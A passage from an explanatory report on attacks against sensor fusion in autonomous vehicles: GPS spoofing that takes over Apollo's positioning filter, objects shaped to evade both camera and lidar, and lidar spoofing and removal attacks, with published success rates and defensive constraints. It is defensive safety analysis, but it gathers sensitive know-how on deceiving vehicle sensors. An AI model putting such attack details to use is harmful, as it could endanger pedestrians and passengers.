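The software merged both sensors' detections into one list, so the camera's detection counted even though the radar reported nothing. This resembles the rule in the earlier three-sensor table that makes the car brake if any sensor reports an obstacle. That rule is vulnerable to phantom obstacles, which the experiment did not include.

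### Confirming an object over several readings

Sensors sometimes briefly report an object that isn't there, so the simulator's tracking software confirms an object only after detecting it at least M times in N sensing periods. Shimizu and colleagues compared requiring 2 detections in 2 periods with requiring 9 in 12, across the range of jammer positions and strengths from the first experiment. The car crashed less often with the 2-of-2 rule, but it sometimes braked too early, which they describe as uncomfortable for the occupants.

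The table below illustrates the trade-off. It assumes that the readings are independent and arrive ten times a second, a rate that does not come from the study.

| | 2 of 2 | 9 of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest time to confirm an object | 0.2 s | 0.9 s |
| Distance travelled in that time at 25 km/h | 1.4 m | 6.3 m |
| Chance of confirming a pedestrian within 12 readings, if jamming hides her in half of them | 91% | 7% |
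| Chance of confirming a phantom within 12 readings, if each has a 10% chance of a false detection | 10% | Under 0.0001% |

With a deceleration of 8 m/s², a car at 25 km/h needs only 3 metres to brake. Under the 9-of-12 rule, it would travel twice that distance before it started braking. The longer rule is far better at rejecting random errors, but it helps little against a deliberate phantom, because a spoofed object that appears in every reading passes the test after 0.9 seconds.

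These experiments cover one driving situation at one speed, with one jammed sensor. Shimizu and colleagues show the camera's benefit for only one jammer position and strength, and the brake did not use the lidar. They also ended each run when the car hit the pedestrian, not when it violated SC1, so a run in which the car braked late and narrowly missed her would count as safe.

### False GPS in a car that checks its position

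Attackers can also target the fusion itself. In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) studied Apollo's positioning software, which combines GPS with an inertial unit and lidar scans matched to a detailed map.

The software uses a Kalman filter. The filter predicts the car's position from its acceleration and rotation, then moves the prediction part of the way towards each new GPS or lidar position. In one dimension, the share of the gap that it closes is

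K = P / (P + R),

where P is the variance of the prediction and R is the variance of the measurement. A filter that is unsure of its own prediction has a large P and follows the measurement closely. A separate test treats a measured position z as an outlier if it is too far from the prediction x:

(z − x)² / (P + R) > 3.841.

Both formulas become more permissive as P grows. The figures below are illustrative.

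| | Confident filter | Unsure filter |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the prediction | 5 cm | 50 cm |
| Standard deviation of the GPS position | 10 cm | 10 cm |
| Largest false offset that passes the test | 22 cm | 1 m |
| Share of the offset that the filter adopts | 20% | 96% |
| Resulting error in position | 4 cm | 96 cm |

After the large jump, the filter's estimated uncertainty falls again because it treats the measurement it just received as accurate. The lidar's position is still correct, but it is now almost a metre from the estimate and fails the test. Shen and colleagues call this a take-over because the false source causes the filter to reject the true one.

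The fusion usually resisted attack. Of the strongest possible attacks that Shen and colleagues calculated, 71% shifted the position by less than 50 cm. A car has to be more than 90 cm off to leave the road and 2.4 metres off to enter the oncoming lane. The take-over appeared only in periods when sensor noise and algorithm errors had made the filter's estimate less certain, and an attacker cannot choose when these periods occur.

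But an attacker who follows the car can wait for them. On six recorded drives, attacks lasting up to two minutes pushed the car off the road in at least 97% of attempts and into the wrong lane in at least 91.3%. They took less than 35 seconds on average. These rates are for the best attack settings on each drive. With settings worked out in advance, the rates were 84.2% and 80.7%. Shen and colleagues assumed that the attacker could control the receiver's position and track the car precisely, and worked mainly from recorded sensor data.

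Obstacle detection does not prevent this, because in cars of this kind only the positioning software checks whether the car is in its lane. Shen and colleagues suggested using a camera that detects lane lines as a fail-safe, and researchers later built such a defence. On recorded drives, it detected every attack of this type without a false alarm, and it could steer the car to a stop within its lane. The defence depends on the lane lines being visible and the camera not being spoofed.

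Other work since 2020 has mostly found further weaknesses:

- Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Ghost Navigator*, argue that earlier studies overlooked how the car's own motion affects GPS spoofing. Their attack scenarios cover fast driving on a straight road, pulling away from a standstill, and speeding up again in a bend.
- *Anomaly detection and secure position estimation* (2025) describes another attack that passes the outlier test and takes the car off the road.
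- *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports the first real-world spoofing of lidar-based positioning, on a robot travelling a long distance. The lidar that should correct a false GPS position can therefore be false too.
- *Neutralization of IMU-Based GPS Spoofing Detection using external IMU sensor and feedback* (2025) proposes a way to keep spoofing GPS despite a check against the inertial unit. It assumes that the attacker has mounted a device on the vehicle, which is a much stronger condition than driving behind it.

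*Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) explains that consistency checks have trouble detecting the best attacks. In these, the false track matches the car's real movements and follows actual roads, so it contradicts neither the inertial unit nor the map. The attacker often needs to know the car's location, route and destination to produce such a track. A receiver with several antennas can still detect the attack by comparing the directions from which the signals arrive, because this check does not depend on where the false track leads.

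### Objects that both camera and lidar miss

An attacker who wants to hide an obstacle from a fused system has to defeat every sensor that could reveal it. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) changed the shape of ordinary objects, such as a traffic cone, so that the software overlooked each object in both the camera image and the lidar points.

They tested the objects against the fusion software in Apollo and Autoware, another open-source driving system, at several levels of realism:

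| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Digital objects in 100 recorded driving scenes for each object type | Over 91% success |
| Objects made for one fusion program, tried on another | About 75% success on average |
| 3D-printed object, filmed by a lidar on a vehicle | Hidden in 107 of 108 frames |
| Miniature scene with a real camera and lidar | Hidden from both in 85–90% of 20 positions |
| Simulated Apollo car approaching the altered cone | 100 collisions in 100 runs |
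| The same car approaching a normal cone | No collisions |

The simulation makes this stronger evidence than most camera-only tests, which show only that the system mislabels an object. But Cao and colleagues assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the fusion software, and the fusion they attacked did not use radar. They acknowledge that a separate emergency brake with radar or ultrasonic sensors might still act, but argue that such brakes are imperfect, citing tests in which popular cars failed to avoid 60% of crashes, and that another vehicle could hit a car that stops suddenly.

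A camera and a lidar work on different physical principles, but they failed together here because both depend on the object's shape. An analyst should therefore check whether one change to the scene could mislead both sensors before treating them as independent.

Deceiving a single sensor can also be enough to corrupt the fused result. According to the survey by Zhang and colleagues, Hallyburton and colleagues manipulated only the lidar, but chose the attack region so that the false data dominated the fused result. Zhang and colleagues still conclude from benchmark studies that fusion makes a system more robust to attacks on one sensor.

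That conclusion rests on few direct tests. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or positioning that Zhang and colleagues examined, researchers had evaluated only four under sensor fusion. Curran, Liu and colleagues (2024) write in *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* that results are hard to compare across studies, because some count a wrong label as success and others count evading a popular defence. They add that the studies seldom show whether the car would do anything dangerous.

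### Lidar spoofing on newer sensors

The threat to a fused system also depends on which lidar the car has. Until recently, nearly all lidar attacks had targeted the Velodyne VLP-16. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) tested nine models, several of them with two newer features. Timing randomisation makes the moment of each laser pulse unpredictable, and pulse fingerprinting gives the pulses a pattern so that the lidar can recognise its own light. Manufacturers introduced both to stop neighbouring lidars from interfering with each other.

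With improved equipment, the group placed more than 6,000 false points in a lidar scan, compared with about 200 in earlier work. But they could create a shape of their choosing on only one model, the VLP-16, although many earlier studies had assumed attackers could do this. Attacks that hide objects were harder to prevent. The newer lidars blocked removal attacks that must be synchronized with the scan, but an attack that needs no synchronization still worked. It could remove over 5,000 points from a 10 by 10 metre area, enough to hide five cars.

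Newer lidars thus make it harder to create phantoms than to hide real objects. However, Sato and colleagues warn that the new features may protect less than people expect, and a specially shaped object can produce false lidar detections without any laser. Letting any single sensor trigger the brakes therefore still risks braking for phantoms.

These experiments took place at distances of up to 10 metres. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) used a private test road and a car travelling at up to 60 km/h. They placed their equipment at the roadside and began the attack when the car was about 110 metres away. A pedestrian stood 2 metres beside the lane, and the researchers measured how often the software failed to detect the pedestrian.

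The researchers used the Livox Horizon, a lidar with newer features, and the Hesai AT128, a lidar with pulse fingerprinting. The AT128 required a stronger attack that uses some knowledge of the lidar's scan timing. The table gives the published attack success rates at 60 km/h and, for comparison, the share of readings in which the software missed the pedestrian without an attack, calculated from the published detection rates.

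| Distance to the pedestrian | Livox: missed without attack | Livox: attack success | Hesai: missed without attack | Hesai: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 68% | 27% |

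On the Livox, the attack clearly worked down to 20 metres, the braking distance Sato and colleagues give for 60 km/h, excluding reaction time. The success rates overstate the attack's effect on the Hesai. Between 20 and 30 metres, the software missed the pedestrian as often without the attack as with it, so the 50% success rate shows no effect. In the last ten metres, it missed the pedestrian less often under attack, probably because there were only four runs at each speed.

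The poor detection of a pedestrian even without an attack is itself a safety problem, and it shows why a test report should include the no-attack result.

In a final experiment, the group attacked a small vehicle that drove itself with Autoware and an older lidar. Without an attack, it stopped 7 metres before an inflatable car. Under attack, it drove into the inflatable car at up to 5 km/h. In a separate run at up to 15 km/h, it stopped for a wall that did not exist and stayed stopped for as long as the attack lasted. The group could not repeat these runs at road speed because of safety concerns and a lack of space.

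Sato and colleagues call sensor fusion "far from being sufficient as a defense". Their experiments do not test this, since the vehicle detected obstacles by lidar alone. They base the judgement on published weaknesses in other sensors and on self-driving cars' heavy reliance on lidar. They also point out that two lidars may give little protection, because designers tend to avoid overlapping scans, so only one lidar may cover each area.

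Sato and colleagues' removal attacks leave a distinctive random pattern in the data, much as jamming does, and they think software could detect it without much difficulty. The car could then treat the lidar as unavailable and slow down. This would not necessarily help against other kinds of attack, such as *PhantomLiDAR* (2025), which uses electromagnetic interference to disturb the lidar's circuits and beam-steering mechanism.

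### Radar as the remaining witness

If an object can deceive the camera and lidar together, radar becomes more important. Evidence on radar spoofing is thinner. Zhang and colleagues list what each type of attack requires but give no success rates:

- **Hiding an object** takes a signal strong enough to saturate the radar, and the signal weakens with distance.
- **Moving an object** to a false position takes a continuous sequence of false signals.
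- **Changing an object's direction** takes precise control of the angle.

The attacker does not always need to know the radar's settings in advance, because some attacks estimate them from its transmissions. Special reflective tags can also hide objects from a radar, or make it detect objects that aren't there, without transmitting anything. A radar that varies its frequencies unpredictably is harder to imitate.

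The radar spoofing attacks in the survey target radar alone, with no camera or lidar to check it against, so they do not show whether radar spoofing would defeat a car that uses all three sensors.

### Tracing an error from sensor to impact

Zhang and colleagues trace an attack from one module to the next with a diagram they call a System Error Propagation Graph. An arrow connects one error to the next only if a stated condition holds, and the graph ends with a physical result, such as a collision.

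Each error also has attributes, including its size, its distance from the car, its precision (how closely the attacker controls it) and its continuity (how reliably it persists from one reading to the next). An attack that succeeds in less than 90% of readings cannot have high continuity. Tracking can raise continuity again, because the tracker bridges short gaps and so may keep tracking a false object.

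Sensor fusion is one of the arrows, and a lidar error passes through it only if the lidar outweighs the other sensors. The table below applies this to a laser that hides a pedestrian. The first two columns are adapted from Zhang and colleagues' account, and the third is an added illustration.

| Step | Condition for the error to continue | Possible design limit |
|---|---|---|
| The lidar fails to detect the pedestrian | The attack keeps working as the car approaches | Use a lidar that recognises its own pulses |
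| The fused list contains no pedestrian | The lidar outweighs the camera and radar | Let the radar or camera add an object without the lidar |
| The tracker has no pedestrian | The misses last longer than the tracker's memory | Keep a lost object in memory for a set time |
| The car does not brake | The pedestrian is in its path, within braking distance | Drive more slowly near crossings |

An STPA control structure shows that feedback should travel from the lidar to the braking computer, but it does not show when false feedback will get through. The graph shows those conditions, so it is useful in the fourth step of STPA. It cannot replace the earlier steps, because it starts from known attacks and does not systematically examine each command. An analyst could use STPA to find "no brake command for a pedestrian in the car's path", then use the graph to find which sensor errors could cause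 it.

The earlier survey by Xu and colleagues also traced attacks through a vehicle's functions and listed 103 possible spoofing routes, 77 of which no earlier study had considered. Zhang and colleagues name only 12 overlooked attacks, some of which are groups of attacks, but they describe the conditions each must meet. Two of the groups directly target fusion, one by combining attacks on camera and lidar and the other by combining attacks on GPS and the inertial unit.

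They tried three others on recorded urban drives, by altering the data or the software's results:

- **Changing labels.** They made the detector switch between "car" and "motorcycle" for the same vehicle. After half a second, the tracker discarded the car and its history, and the software no longer predicted where the vehicle would go.
- **Delayed lidar.** They held back the lidar data by one second. The fused result then missed a vehicle only 10 metres ahead.
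- **A false position.** They shifted the car's estimate of its own position by less than a metre. The software wrongly predicted that another vehicle would accelerate towards the car.

The delay matters most for a fusion constraint because it requires no false data from either sensor. At 50 km/h, a lidar reading that is one second old places a stationary obstacle 14 metres too far away. Earlier studies usually considered delays below half a second, but Zhang and colleagues cite attacks that slow detection by more than eight seconds in some cases. The false position, like the earlier cases in which false GPS hid obstacles, shows that positioning and obstacle detection are not fully separate sources. None of these three trials involved a physical attack or a moving car.

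To check the method, Zhang and colleagues asked 15 security researchers to each review a graph of a paper they had written or knew well. At least 90% rated the graphs correct or largely correct on each of six measures. Only 53% were satisfied with how the graphs represent uncertainty. This is a serious limitation for fusion, because the outcome depends on how much weight the software gives each sensor.

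### Drafting the graphs with language models

Drawing such a graph by hand takes expertise, so Zhang and colleagues also tested whether language models could do it. They gave OpenAI's o3, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the definitions and the full text of each attack paper. Every resulting graph contained a complete chain from attack to impact. Experts found no mistakes in 65–70% of the graphs, one or two in 25–30%, and several in at most 5%. Typically, the models invented errors in the chain or added links that the paper did not support.

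The experts also accepted 80–100% of the stronger attacks that the models suggested. They judged these attacks only on paper, so their acceptance is weak evidence that the attacks would work on a vehicle.

An invented link in a safety analysis may lead engineers to look for a problem that does not exist, but a missing link is worse because nobody will test it. Links may be missing even when the analysis contains a complete chain, since an attack may have several routes to a collision. The task was also easier than a real STPA because each paper already described its attack, while an analyst who starts with a new car has to find the scenarios first. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes than these three, which all date from 2025 or earlier, but the graphs would still need the same expert check.

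### What a fusion constraint has to state

The table below lists the conditions that the experiments show a fusion constraint must include, with example wording for a car travelling at 60 km/h.

| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| Which sensors may be false together | One object may deceive both the camera and the lidar |
| Response to a possible hidden object | If only the radar reports an obstacle, start slowing down at once |
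| Response to a possible phantom | Brake fully only if a second sensor confirms the obstacle or it is within braking distance |
| Time allowed for confirmation | Confirm an obstacle after two detections in a row, at ten readings a second |
| Maximum age of the data | Treat the lidar as unavailable if its data are more than 0.1 s old |
| Limit on a single position source | If the estimated position and the camera's view of the lane lines differ by 30 cm for half a second, stop in the lane without using GPS |
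| Equipment and surroundings | The named lidar model and software version, in daylight and darkness |

The confirmation rule, the age of the data and the speed have to fit together. If the car needs M detections at f readings a second, and its data are τ seconds old, the first correct detection has to come at a distance of at least

d = v²/2a + v(M/f + τ).

At 60 km/h, with a deceleration of 8 m/s², ten readings a second and data 0.1 seconds old, a car needs 22 metres to stop if it brakes after two detections and 34 metres if it brakes after nine. In the road tests, the attack on the Hesai lidar still hid the pedestrian in most readings at 34 metres, but had no visible effect at 22. A rule that requires nine detections would therefore depend on readings that the attacker can still suppress. A rule that requires two could use later readings, but the software missed the pedestrian in about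 half of those even without an attack. The car would need another sensor or a lower speed to meet the constraint.

A positioning limit of 30 cm leaves a margin before the 90 cm at which the car leaves the road, but worn lane lines may cause false alarms. Testers should therefore also run each rule without an attack, and count unnecessary stops as well as collisions. They should run new tests after changing the lidar or fusion software, because either change can affect which objects an attacker can hide.
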